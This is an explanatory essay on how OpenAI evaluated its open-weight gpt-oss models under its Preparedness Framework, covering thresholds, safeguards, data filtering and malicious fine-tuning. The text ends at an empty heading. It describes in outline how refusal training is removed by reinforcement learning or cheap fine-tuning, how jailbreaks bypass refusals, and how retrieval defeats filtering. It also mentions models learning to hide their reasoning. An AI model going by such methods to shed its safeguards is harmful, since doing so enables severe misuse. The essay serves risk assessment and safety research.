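# How OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to the open-weight gpt-oss models

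## The gpt-oss release and the rules it had to meet

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are two large language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published on 5 August 2025. They are *open-weight* models: anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and modify them without OpenAI's involvement. The company had not put out a language model on those terms since GPT-2 in 2019. By 2025 it also had a written safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in which it undertakes not to deploy models with certain dangerous capabilities until it has built safeguards against their misuse. Many of the safeguards around ChatGPT run on OpenAI's own servers, though, and a downloaded model has no connection to those servers. To justify the release, OpenAI trained private copies of the larger model for dangerous work in biology and in hacking, and concluded that even these fell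 short of the level at which safeguards become compulsory.

### The two models

Both models read and write only text. They are *reasoning* models, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer, and users can set how much of this reasoning they do. OpenAI released them under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification, and added its own usage policy. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, or *weights*, the values that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces. The figures below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the release.

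| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| File size | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Hardware needed to run it | one 80 GB graphics processor | as little as 16 GB of memory |

The total and active parameter counts differ because the models use a *mixture of experts* design. Each layer holds many small sub-networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). gpt-oss-120b has 128 per layer and uses four at a time. OpenAI also stored most of the weights at little more than four bits each, which lets the larger model fit on a single processor. Training that model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. An attacker who downloads the weights gets the result of that training for free and pays only for any further training.

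On the same day, OpenAI gave two accounts of the models' strength that do not quite agree. It compared them with o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that it offered only as a service, and with the older o3-mini. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss-120b beats o3-mini and "approaches" o4-mini. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), its announcement for general readers, it wrote that the same model "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on competition programming, general problem solving and tool use, and outperforms it on health questions and competition mathematics.

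The scores on MMMLU, a knowledge test in 14 languages, support the more modest version. gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3 per cent, against 80.7 for o3-mini, 85.2 for o4-mini and 88.8 for o3. This is only one test, and it mainly measures knowledge. On HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3. The results suggest that the larger model was close to o4-mini at reasoning and some way behind o3 in breadth of knowledge. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one in mathematics (98.7 per cent against 97.9 on the 2025 AIME, a school competition, when both could use tools) but worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5 per cent against 80.1 on GPQA Diamond). The science score is more relevant to biological risk, and it is some reason to concentrate safety tests on the larger model, as OpenAI did.

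None of these comparisons included a rival's open model. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that OpenAI declined to benchmark the two gpt-oss models against Chinese systems such as DeepSeek and Qwen and left those tests to others in the field.

### Training, refusals and publication

A language model gets most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text. OpenAI filtered the pretraining text for gpt-oss to remove harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, with filters it had already used for an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the same weights. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and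 the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so nobody has to write out the right answer for the model to copy. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on examples and then put it through a large amount of reinforcement learning.

*Refusal training* uses the same techniques to reward the model for turning down requests for, say, illicit advice, and for continuing to refuse when a user tries to trick it (a "jailbreak"). The downloaded file contains no separate mechanism for blocking requests. The refusals are a tendency in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train it away. OpenAI conceded in the model card, writing of the models, that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals" or train them directly for harm, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access afterwards.

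OpenAI usually sells access to a model through an *API* (application programming interface). A customer's program sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets text back, and the weights never leave the company. OpenAI can watch the traffic, block a request, close an account or retire the model. It had used these powers against hostile hacking groups, and it told the US government in a comment on open weights that it could not have disrupted those groups if they had been running the models on their own hardware. Anyone who builds a product on gpt-oss has to supply such protections themselves. Because other people would build these systems, OpenAI called its document a model card rather than a "system card", its name for the reports on its own products.

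Press coverage often loosely described the models as "open source". Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* defines an open-source model as one that comes with its code, training data and methods, and an open-weight model as one that comes with its trained parameters. OpenAI withheld its training data and much of its method, but an attacker can fine-tune the models without either.

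### The Preparedness Framework

The rules for the release are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of which came out on 15 April 2025. The framework deliberately covers only *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that helps with fraud or harassment may break other OpenAI rules, but this framework does not cover those harms.

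Within that scope, OpenAI measures three *Tracked Categories*: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is "net new" if nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and without the most advanced AI.

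Each category has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model at High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a model at Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI stated in April 2025 that it had no model at Critical, so High was the threshold that mattered for gpt-oss.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so probably someone closer to a science student than to a random member of the public. Assistance is counterfactual if it adds to what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools of 2021, which included search engines and online journals but not ChatGPT. High concerns known threats, while helping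 an expert to develop a dangerous novel threat falls under Critical. It would be unethical to test for High directly by having novices try to make a weapon with and without the model, so OpenAI has to infer the answer from proxies, such as questions about laboratory troubleshooting.

A model reaches High in cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this either by automating operations from start to finish "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The cyber definition doesn't mention novices or a 2021 baseline. The worry is that attacks could multiply if they no longer needed skilled people's time. Whether a model meets the definition depends heavily on what counts as "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant", and OpenAI attaches no numbers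 to either term.

A model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

If OpenAI finds that a model reaches High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before deploying it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the summary OpenAI published alongside the framework, repeats this condition and makes no exception for how a model is deployed. The requirement does not apply below High. This finding matters a great deal for a model whose weights OpenAI plans to publish, because High would require safeguards that still work when other people control the model.

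Two passages in the framework deal directly with published weights. OpenAI lists "releasing weights" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under assessment. It also commits its testers to approximating what an adversary could get out of the model, by testing a version that rarely refuses and by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on the capabilities a model may later show, because methods for eliciting them keep improving.

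OpenAI staff first run automated tests. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability level. Staff report the results to the *Safety Advisory Group* (SAG), an internal panel of leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or laboratory studies. If the model is High, SAG also judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient.

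SAG only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision, with or without SAG's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints SAG's members and chair. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision and demand reports from the leadership, and the board itself can reverse the decision if necessary. Outside experts may advise at several points, but OpenAI does not need consent from anyone outside the company.

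### From GPT-2 to August 2025

OpenAI worried about publishing weights long before it had a Preparedness Framework. When it unveiled GPT-2 in February 2019 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), it released only a small version because it feared people might use the full model to generate deceptive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. With GPT-3, in 2020, it stopped publishing weights and offered access through an API instead. OpenAI argued that the revenue would pay for research and that few outsiders could afford to run so large a model. It also cited safety, since it could cut off harmful uses of an API but could not withdraw a model it had given away.

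Competition reopened the question of whether OpenAI should release model weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open model that was cheap to build. Soon afterwards a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing weights. He replied, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". In the full answer, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not the company's highest priority.

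Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced an open-weight model for the coming months. *OpenAI to release new 'open' language model in coming months* (Desmarais, 2025) attributed the decision to pressure from DeepSeek and from Meta's Llama models. Altman promised to evaluate the model under the Preparedness Framework like any other. In a post quoted in *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (Tom's Guide, 2025), he also promised "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". OpenAI published the version of the framework that would apply in August fifteen days after the announcement.

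OpenAI then delayed the release twice. On 10 June Altman wrote that the model would come later in the summer because the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) reported. His post gave no safety reason. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without a new date, writing that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* presented this delay as a sign of OpenAI's difficulty in keeping pace with Chinese open models. Altman's own explanation, quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, was that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". His colleague Aidan Clark said, "This one can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI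 delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The models came out 25 days after the July postponement.

### OpenAI's two questions

OpenAI ran its automated tests on the version of gpt-oss-120b it planned to release, and the model stayed below the indicative thresholds for High in all three Tracked Categories. This result was not enough under the framework, because a model that refuses requests can score lower than its knowledge would allow, and because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. OpenAI therefore tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It built fine-tuned versions for the two domains, which it did not release, and SAG concluded from the tests that neither reached High. OpenAI did not do the same for AI self-improvement, the third Tracked Category.

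OpenAI also asked whether publishing the model would "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities in open foundation models", and concluded that it would not, because other open models already scored at or near the same level on most of its biology tests. The High threshold for biology compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, not with one who has other companies' recent models. Under the framework, OpenAI considers such models only when it judges how strong its safeguards need to be. If the fine-tuned model really was below High, the framework did not require OpenAI to answer this question. OpenAI did not ask an equivalent question about cybersecurity.

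## Which safeguards survive a download

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can deploy a model that could help someone cause severe harm, as long as it first puts good enough safeguards in place. OpenAI judges the risk that remains with those safeguards, an approach called *post-mitigation reasoning* ("mitigation" is OpenAI's older word for a safeguard). This makes sense for a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers. If the model can explain how to grow a pathogen but refuses to, and OpenAI bans people who keep asking, the public faces much less danger than the model's capabilities alone would suggest. But if OpenAI publishes the weights, an attacker can choose which safeguards to keep.

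### From "Medium" to "sufficiently minimize"

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, OpenAI planned to grade each model twice in every risk category, as Low, Medium, High or Critical. For the *pre-mitigation* grade, staff would test the model without safeguards, including copies they had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. For the *post-mitigation* grade, they would repeat the tests with the model's safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy the model only if its post-mitigation grade was Medium or lower. In an invented scorecard that the document includes as an illustration, a model completes some freelance jobs before mitigation and none afterwards, and its autonomy grade falls from Medium to Low.

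In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US telecoms agency, was seeking views on open-weight models. OpenAI told it that developers of the most expensive models should assess them for catastrophic risk whether they planned to publish the weights or sell access. It also raised two complications that apply only to published weights. Testers should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. Developers also "may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards", which are protections outside the model such as traffic monitoring, because a user who holds the weights can often remove them. OpenAI added that this mattered little at the time, since it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky.

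If both complications hold, the post-mitigation grade means little for an open model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on its malicious fine-tuning, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that rewarded it for complying and for biological skill, it beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent. A tester who looked only at the safeguarded model would have recorded no danger. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, because their developers estimated harm from how often the released model refused.

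Under its 2023 policy, OpenAI wanted staff to look for the "worst known case" even with mitigations in place. For an open model, the worst case is an attacker who has removed the mitigations, so the grades with and without mitigations come from the same test unless a safeguard withstands the attack.

OpenAI abandoned the two grades in version 2 of the framework, along with the labels Low and Medium. It now calls re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and says it will assess how well each safeguard works instead. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The new method is better, but the standard is vaguer because OpenAI puts no number or level of confidence on "sufficiently". In 2023, Medium had a definition (in biology, the model could help existing experts to create a known threat), so an outsider could at least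 ask whether the mitigated model met it. OpenAI still considers risk after mitigation, as its internal review panel, SAG, assesses the remaining risk "net of safeguards".

### What version 2 says about giving out weights

OpenAI says in section 3.2 that it reassesses a model whose weights it publishes because its existing reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards may be "no longer reasonably applicable". It therefore accepts that a safety argument for a hosted model does not carry over to a downloadable copy. However, its commitment to fine-tune models during testing has narrowed. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models in general, but version 2 of the framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release.

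To choose safeguards under section 4.1, OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways severe harm could occur "in the proposed deployment". It matches each of them to a safeguard, then picks a way to measure whether the safeguard works and a score it must reach. Under section 4.2, the results go into a *Safeguards Report*, and SAG decides whether they are good enough, taking into account the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. SAG can approve the deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend different "deployment conditions".

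Appendix C.1 has OpenAI's examples of safeguards against malicious users. They support three kinds of claim, and OpenAI has to establish at least one of them for every plausible route to harm:

- *Robustness*: malicious users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, for instance because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
- *Usage monitoring*: the model may help a malicious user, but monitors "can stop or catch" that person before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
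- *Trust-based access*: the people who get access will not use the model in a dangerous way.

OpenAI mentions weight release again in the appendix under trust-based access, where it lists "variation across actors, e.g. rate-limits, fine-tuning access, releasing weights". The most natural reading is that OpenAI might give weights to customers it trusts and withhold them from those it doesn't. The appendix has no example of a safeguard for weights released to everyone, though OpenAI warns that the list is illustrative and that many of the techniques need more research.

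### The safeguards one by one

| Safeguard | Claim it supports | Where it operates | After the release of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Robustness | In the weights | Present by default, but further training removes it |
| Monitoring and blocking of requests | Usage monitoring | On the host's servers | OpenAI's is gone; other hosts may build their own |
| Account bans, reports to police | Usage monitoring | In OpenAI's customer accounts | Gone |
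| Restricted access, identity checks | Trust-based access | Before a user gets the model | Gone |
| Filtered pretraining data | Robustness | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Remains, to the extent that the knowledge is really missing |
| Licence and usage policy | Trust-based access, weakly | In law and contract | Still applies, but OpenAI cannot see breaches |

Refusal training on gpt-oss worked well by the usual measures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers to known jailbreak prompts about 98 or 99 per cent of the time, much like o4-mini. This helps against casual misusers who run the model unmodified, but does little against someone prepared to fine-tune it. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero with one extra stage of reinforcement learning, and they report that the model could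 keep its scores on general benchmarks. They had OpenAI's own training software, but people with far fewer resources have done the same to other models. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of its report on open weights, cites researchers who stripped the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Most attackers would not need to spend even that, because one person can remove the refusals and upload the result, as people had already done with versions of DeepSeek's R1.

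Monitoring can survive a download only when someone other than the attacker hosts the model. Many people will use gpt-oss through a company that hosts it, and that company can filter requests and close accounts if it wants to. OpenAI tried to help such companies by putting no direct training pressure on the models' chains of thought, because it worries that a model punished for "bad thoughts" learns to hide them. A readable chain of thought gives a host something to monitor. A host can also write its rules into the *system message* (standing instructions that should outrank a user's), but this gives weaker protection than OpenAI gets from o4-mini. In a test where users try to make the model violate its system message, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.78 and o4-mini 0.92. Developers can improve on this by fine-tuning the model themselves.

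OpenAI deliberately gave up restricted access by releasing the models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone take a copy. It therefore cannot claim anything about who will have them. The licence and usage policy remain formally binding and probably influence companies with lawyers, but they are unlikely to deter anyone planning a biological attack. OpenAI also cannot observe what people do with their copies.

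Safeguards on hosted models also fail. NTIA notes that users jailbreak closed models and sometimes fine-tune them through an API. The provider can respond by screening customers' training data and mixing in examples of safe behaviour, but these countermeasures do not work reliably once users have the weights. The agency also acknowledged "limited technical understanding" of how well different safeguards work. Still, releasing the weights makes a large difference, because an attacker can then remove a safeguard permanently instead of having to get around it again each time OpenAI repairs it.

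### The pretraining filter and its test

Filtered pretraining data are the exception in the table. Refusal training discourages the model from using knowledge it still has, but if the model never learned the material, an attacker has to add it. OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters and, according to Wallace and colleagues, also cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

OpenAI then tested whether the downsampling had made any difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models score about the same on general benchmarks such as GPQA (science) and AIME (mathematics), so if halving the data had worked, o4-mini should have done better on biology. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI trained away o4-mini's refusals with the same mixture of data it had used on gpt-oss. The two models did about equally well on the biology tests. Wallace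 and colleagues describe gpt-oss as "not off trend" and conclude that the downsampling had no substantial effect.

The one safeguard that could have survived a download did not measurably reduce the capability it targeted. More optimistically, Wallace and colleagues also infer that an attacker may not gain much by putting biology data back, because removing half the data affected the model so little. That seems reasonable for the halved datasets, but it doesn't follow for the text that the GPT-4o filters removed entirely. The paper lists as a limitation that adding those documents back could make the model more capable.

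The test is also fairly weak evidence about filtering in general. o4-mini and gpt-oss may differ in many ways besides their biology data, and GPQA contains biology questions, so it isn't an independent measure of general ability. Halving a dataset is also a mild intervention, because a fact that appears in forty documents will still appear in about twenty. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, once on the full data and once on the filtered data, but at the scale of gpt-oss-120b that would take another run of around two million GPU-hours.

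### Tamper resistance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran that cleaner experiment on small models the same month gpt-oss came out. They work mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They asked whether filtering can make a model *tamper-resistant*, meaning that the safeguard holds even when an attacker changes the weights.

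The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One saw unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched each document for terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary and kept those with fewer than two matches, which was over 90 per cent of them. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the rest. In a milder version, for the last stretch of training, a small language model read the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation for training. The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself.

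The filtered models scored low on WMDP-Bio and showed no loss on unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked them by fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. The team reports that attackers had consistently undone earlier tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps or fewer. Those methods are applied to a finished model. *Circuit breaking*, for example, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Filtering outperformed the post-training methods in the comparison by more than a factor of ten.

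For a developer who wants to publish weights, this is the most encouraging result here, and it suggests that OpenAI's filter may have failed because it was not strict enough. But the evidence is limited. The attack used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training, while the attacker OpenAI simulated for gpt-oss had millions of dollars' worth of computing. gpt-oss-120b has about seventeen times as many parameters as these models and can reason at length, so it might fill some gaps by itself. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge and does not show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

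The most serious limit of filtering is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their input, for instance when a search tool had fetched it. Circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave the biology version of its simulated attacker extra training in browsing. A model that can browse can look up much of what a filter has removed. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, where much of the dangerous skill is ordinary programming skill that no developer would want to remove.

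As of August 2025, a developer could make a safeguard considerably harder to remove, at least on small models, but could not guarantee that a determined attacker would fail.

### OpenAI's argument, premise by premise

The argument below is a rough reconstruction of OpenAI's case for the release, based on the framework, the model card and the paper by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI did not set out its case as a formal argument.

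1. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deployment only if a model reaches High in a Tracked Category.
2. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals and train it further, so OpenAI has to judge an open-weight model as it would be after such training.
3. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning was about as effective as anything a realistic attacker could do.
4. After that fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b was still below High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity.
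5. In AI self-improvement, the model was so far below High that further fine-tuning would not have closed the gap.
6. gpt-oss-20b is the less capable model, so whatever holds for gpt-oss-120b holds for it too.
7. Therefore no version of gpt-oss that a realistic attacker could make reaches High, and OpenAI did not need safeguards that survive a download.

The rule about High comes directly from the framework. OpenAI concedes the point about modification, and the evidence for it is overwhelming. The premises about self-improvement and the smaller model both look plausible, but OpenAI argued for them without running a fine-tuning test on either. Wallace and colleagues write that self-improvement is "not close to high capability" and that incremental fine-tuning is unlikely to make much difference.

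The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the capability finding, that is, on the claims that the simulated attack was strong enough and that the attacked model stayed below High. The same argument would hold if OpenAI had skipped refusal training and the pretraining filter and had published the weights without a usage policy. The argument also does not depend on OpenAI's comparison with rival open models, although Wallace and colleagues gave such comparisons more weight than in earlier releases because of the "lack of meaningful post-release interventions".

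One strength of this argument is that it gives safeguards no credit, so it still holds if a safeguard fails. OpenAI also held gpt-oss to a stricter test than developers use when they only count refusals. It had always justified its releases this way. In the introduction to version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" until then, and that stronger models would require safeguards it could rely on.

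The drawback is that no other safeguard remains if the capability finding is wrong. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and deployed it with added safeguards. Taking the same precaution with gpt-oss would probably have meant not releasing it. So OpenAI had a stronger reason to want a result below High for gpt-oss, where an error would do more damage. This doesn't show that SAG's judgement was biased, but it is a reason to want unusually good evidence for that judgement.

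### If gpt-oss had reached High

If SAG had concluded from the same tests that the fine-tuned model was High in biology, OpenAI would have needed, under version 2, both safeguards against misuse and security controls to a High standard.

The security controls alone would have been awkward to apply to an open-weight model, because they include strict limits on who can access it. In the 2023 version of the framework, OpenAI explained that it hardens security to stop anyone from getting around its mitigations "via exfiltration", meaning by stealing the weights. Someone who downloads published weights is in the same position as someone who stole them. In version 2, OpenAI doesn't discuss how such controls would apply to a model it intends to give away.

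If gpt-oss had tested at High, OpenAI could not have justified the release by claiming that the model's safeguards against misuse were robust. OpenAI tests an open-weight model after fine-tuning it as an attacker would, so any safeguard that survives fine-tuning already lowers the score that SAG sees. If the model still tests at High, its built-in safeguards have failed. Better filtering or some future tamper-resistance method could help a model stay below High, but neither could make a High result acceptable.

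OpenAI cannot monitor usage without a connection to the user. Trust-based access could work, and SAG could have recommended it as an alternative deployment condition. OpenAI might have offered the model through its API, or given the weights to a few vetted organisations under contract. Either would have been reasonable, but neither would have been the release Altman had promised.

The framework also has a clause on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. The last condition is hard to interpret if both models are open, because better refusals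 hardly make one model more protective when an attacker can remove them from both. OpenAI did not invoke the clause for gpt-oss.

The remaining safeguards lie outside the model. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI wrote that if a model posed severe risks, making its open release safer "may rely on increasing the resilience of the external environment". For cyberattacks, this could mean giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to the model to improve their defences. For biology, it could mean better screening of synthetic DNA orders, or public health systems that detect outbreaks sooner. The developer might sell limited API access until the defences were ready, then publish the weights. None of the three claims in Appendix C.1 covers such measures, although OpenAI does not treat the list as complete. OpenAI also does not explain how SAG would measure their effect, and most of them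 depend on governments and on companies in other industries. They would have taken far longer than the few weeks by which OpenAI postponed the release in July.

The last option would have been to publish a weaker model, such as the smaller one alone (if it tested below High) or a version retrained on more strictly filtered data. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI says that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". This is true of a model that the company hosts, since it can restrict how people use the capability. For an open-weight model, reducing capability is almost the only change a developer can make that lasts after the weights are public.

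In practice, High was the limit on what OpenAI could publish under its own rules, though the company never described it that way. Wallace and colleagues write that if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High. They expect that developers who want to keep publishing weights safely will probably need ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, as well as much more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

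## What malicious fine-tuning simulates

OpenAI's case for the release depends on the claim that the company attacked gpt-oss-120b about as effectively as any realistic attacker could. Wallace and colleagues describe its attack, *malicious fine-tuning* (MFT), as an attempt to elicit the most a model can do by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in a dangerous domain. OpenAI's model card calls the same procedure "adversarial training", a confusing name because machine-learning researchers normally use it for training that makes a model harder to fool.

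### Attacking the weights

OpenAI had to test the model that MFT produced like any other. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main methods of testing for misuse: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. Testers can use any of these on a model as released or on a fine-tuned copy, and the results may be very different.

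Red-teamers usually look for inputs, such as jailbreaks, that make the model misbehave without changing its weights. A jailbreak affects only the conversation in which it is used. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can also teach the model new skills.

In its biology tests, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models. It got past those models' refusals with jailbreaks and by asking repeatedly for answers until one complied. OpenAI also tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss. Developers need that result too, since most users will never alter the weights, but it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

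### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues simulate an adversary with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in the harmful domain, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. They assume that this adversary could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do substantial further training on someone else's model.

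It makes sense to test against an attacker who has money and skill but could not build a model like gpt-oss. Attackers with less money or skill should do worse, so the test covers them too. Attackers who could build their own gpt-oss would gain much less from downloading it.

The budget alone doesn't separate these groups, though. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI spent on training gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million. An attacker with $1 million could buy about a quarter of that computing, and one with $9 million could buy about twice as much. So the main things stopping this attacker from building the model alone must be expertise, data and the cost of the experiments needed before a successful run. This attacker is very well equipped by the standards of terrorist groups.

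Zhang argues that developers usually leave such assumptions implicit. Zhang suggests that they write the assumptions down before testing, as medical researchers register the analysis plan for a trial, and describe the attacker by six attributes. The six attributes of OpenAI's attacker are roughly as follows.

| Attribute | What Wallace and colleagues specify |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | High: technical expertise and knowledge of machine learning |
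| Prior domain knowledge | Not stated, though the attacker can collect data in the harmful domain |
| Organisational capacity | Not stated |
| Operational infrastructure | Strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning |
| Financial capacity | A large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars |
| Time horizon | Not stated |

The missing time horizon is probably the most important gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI asked its reviewers for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, but an attacker has no launch date and can keep trying for years.

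Wallace and colleagues also aimed to study how easily someone could apply stronger elicitation once the model was public. METR had urged OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about the computing power, expertise and data available to attackers with few resources. OpenAI added some wording to the paper and left cost estimates for later. The paper therefore shows roughly what a rich attacker could achieve, but not how little a poorer one could spend to achieve most of it.

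Simulating a team with millions of dollars is relevant to the High threshold for biology, which concerns *novices*, because the people who fine-tune a model need not be the people who misuse it. A skilled team could fine-tune the model once and upload the result for novices to download. Wallace and colleagues make a related point about their training data. A novice probably couldn't have assembled some of it, so including it helps them estimate an "upper bound" on how much a novice could gain.

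The same reasoning makes the upper limit on the attacker's resources harder to defend. METR noted that OpenAI had not asked it whether gpt-oss would pose risks if someone with more resources increased its dangerous capabilities, on purpose or by accident. Its example is a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own business and then publishes the weights. The start-up means no harm, but a novice could use its model as easily as one made by criminals. METR regards this case as outside OpenAI's threat model.

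Wallace and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they write that dangerous skills could be a by-product of fine-tuning for harmless purposes, such as general science. In their threat model, however, the well-meaning developer has no more resources than the malicious one. One could reasonably reply that a company able to retrain a model on that scale could start from somebody else's open model instead. That bears on how much difference OpenAI's release makes, but it doesn't show that a retrained gpt-oss would stay below High.

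### Removing the refusals

OpenAI first made a *helpful-only* version of gpt-oss, which complies with requests that the released version would refuse. It did this with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers complying with unsafe prompts. This brought refusals close to zero, and Wallace and colleagues had to adjust the training settings only slightly to preserve the model's general scores.

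The general scores matter to that result because careless fine-tuning can damage a model's reasoning, and an attacker gains little from a model that obeys but reasons poorly. Earlier researchers had removed refusals by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead, and says its training software adds new capabilities while preserving the way the model reasons.

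OpenAI also makes helpful-only versions of its hosted models for testing, as it had recently done for ChatGPT agent, but those weights stay inside the company.

Losing the refusals mattered far more in biology than in hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's cyber tests, so there was nothing to remove. In biology, it refused often on only one of the four main tests, since most of the questions in the others were harmless laboratory problems that stand in for dangerous ones. OpenAI published scores for the helpful-only version next to those for the fully trained one. This lets readers separate the gains from obedience from the gains in skill, which METR had asked for. (In an appendix to the model card, OpenAI calls the removal of refusals "naughtification".)

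### Training for a domain

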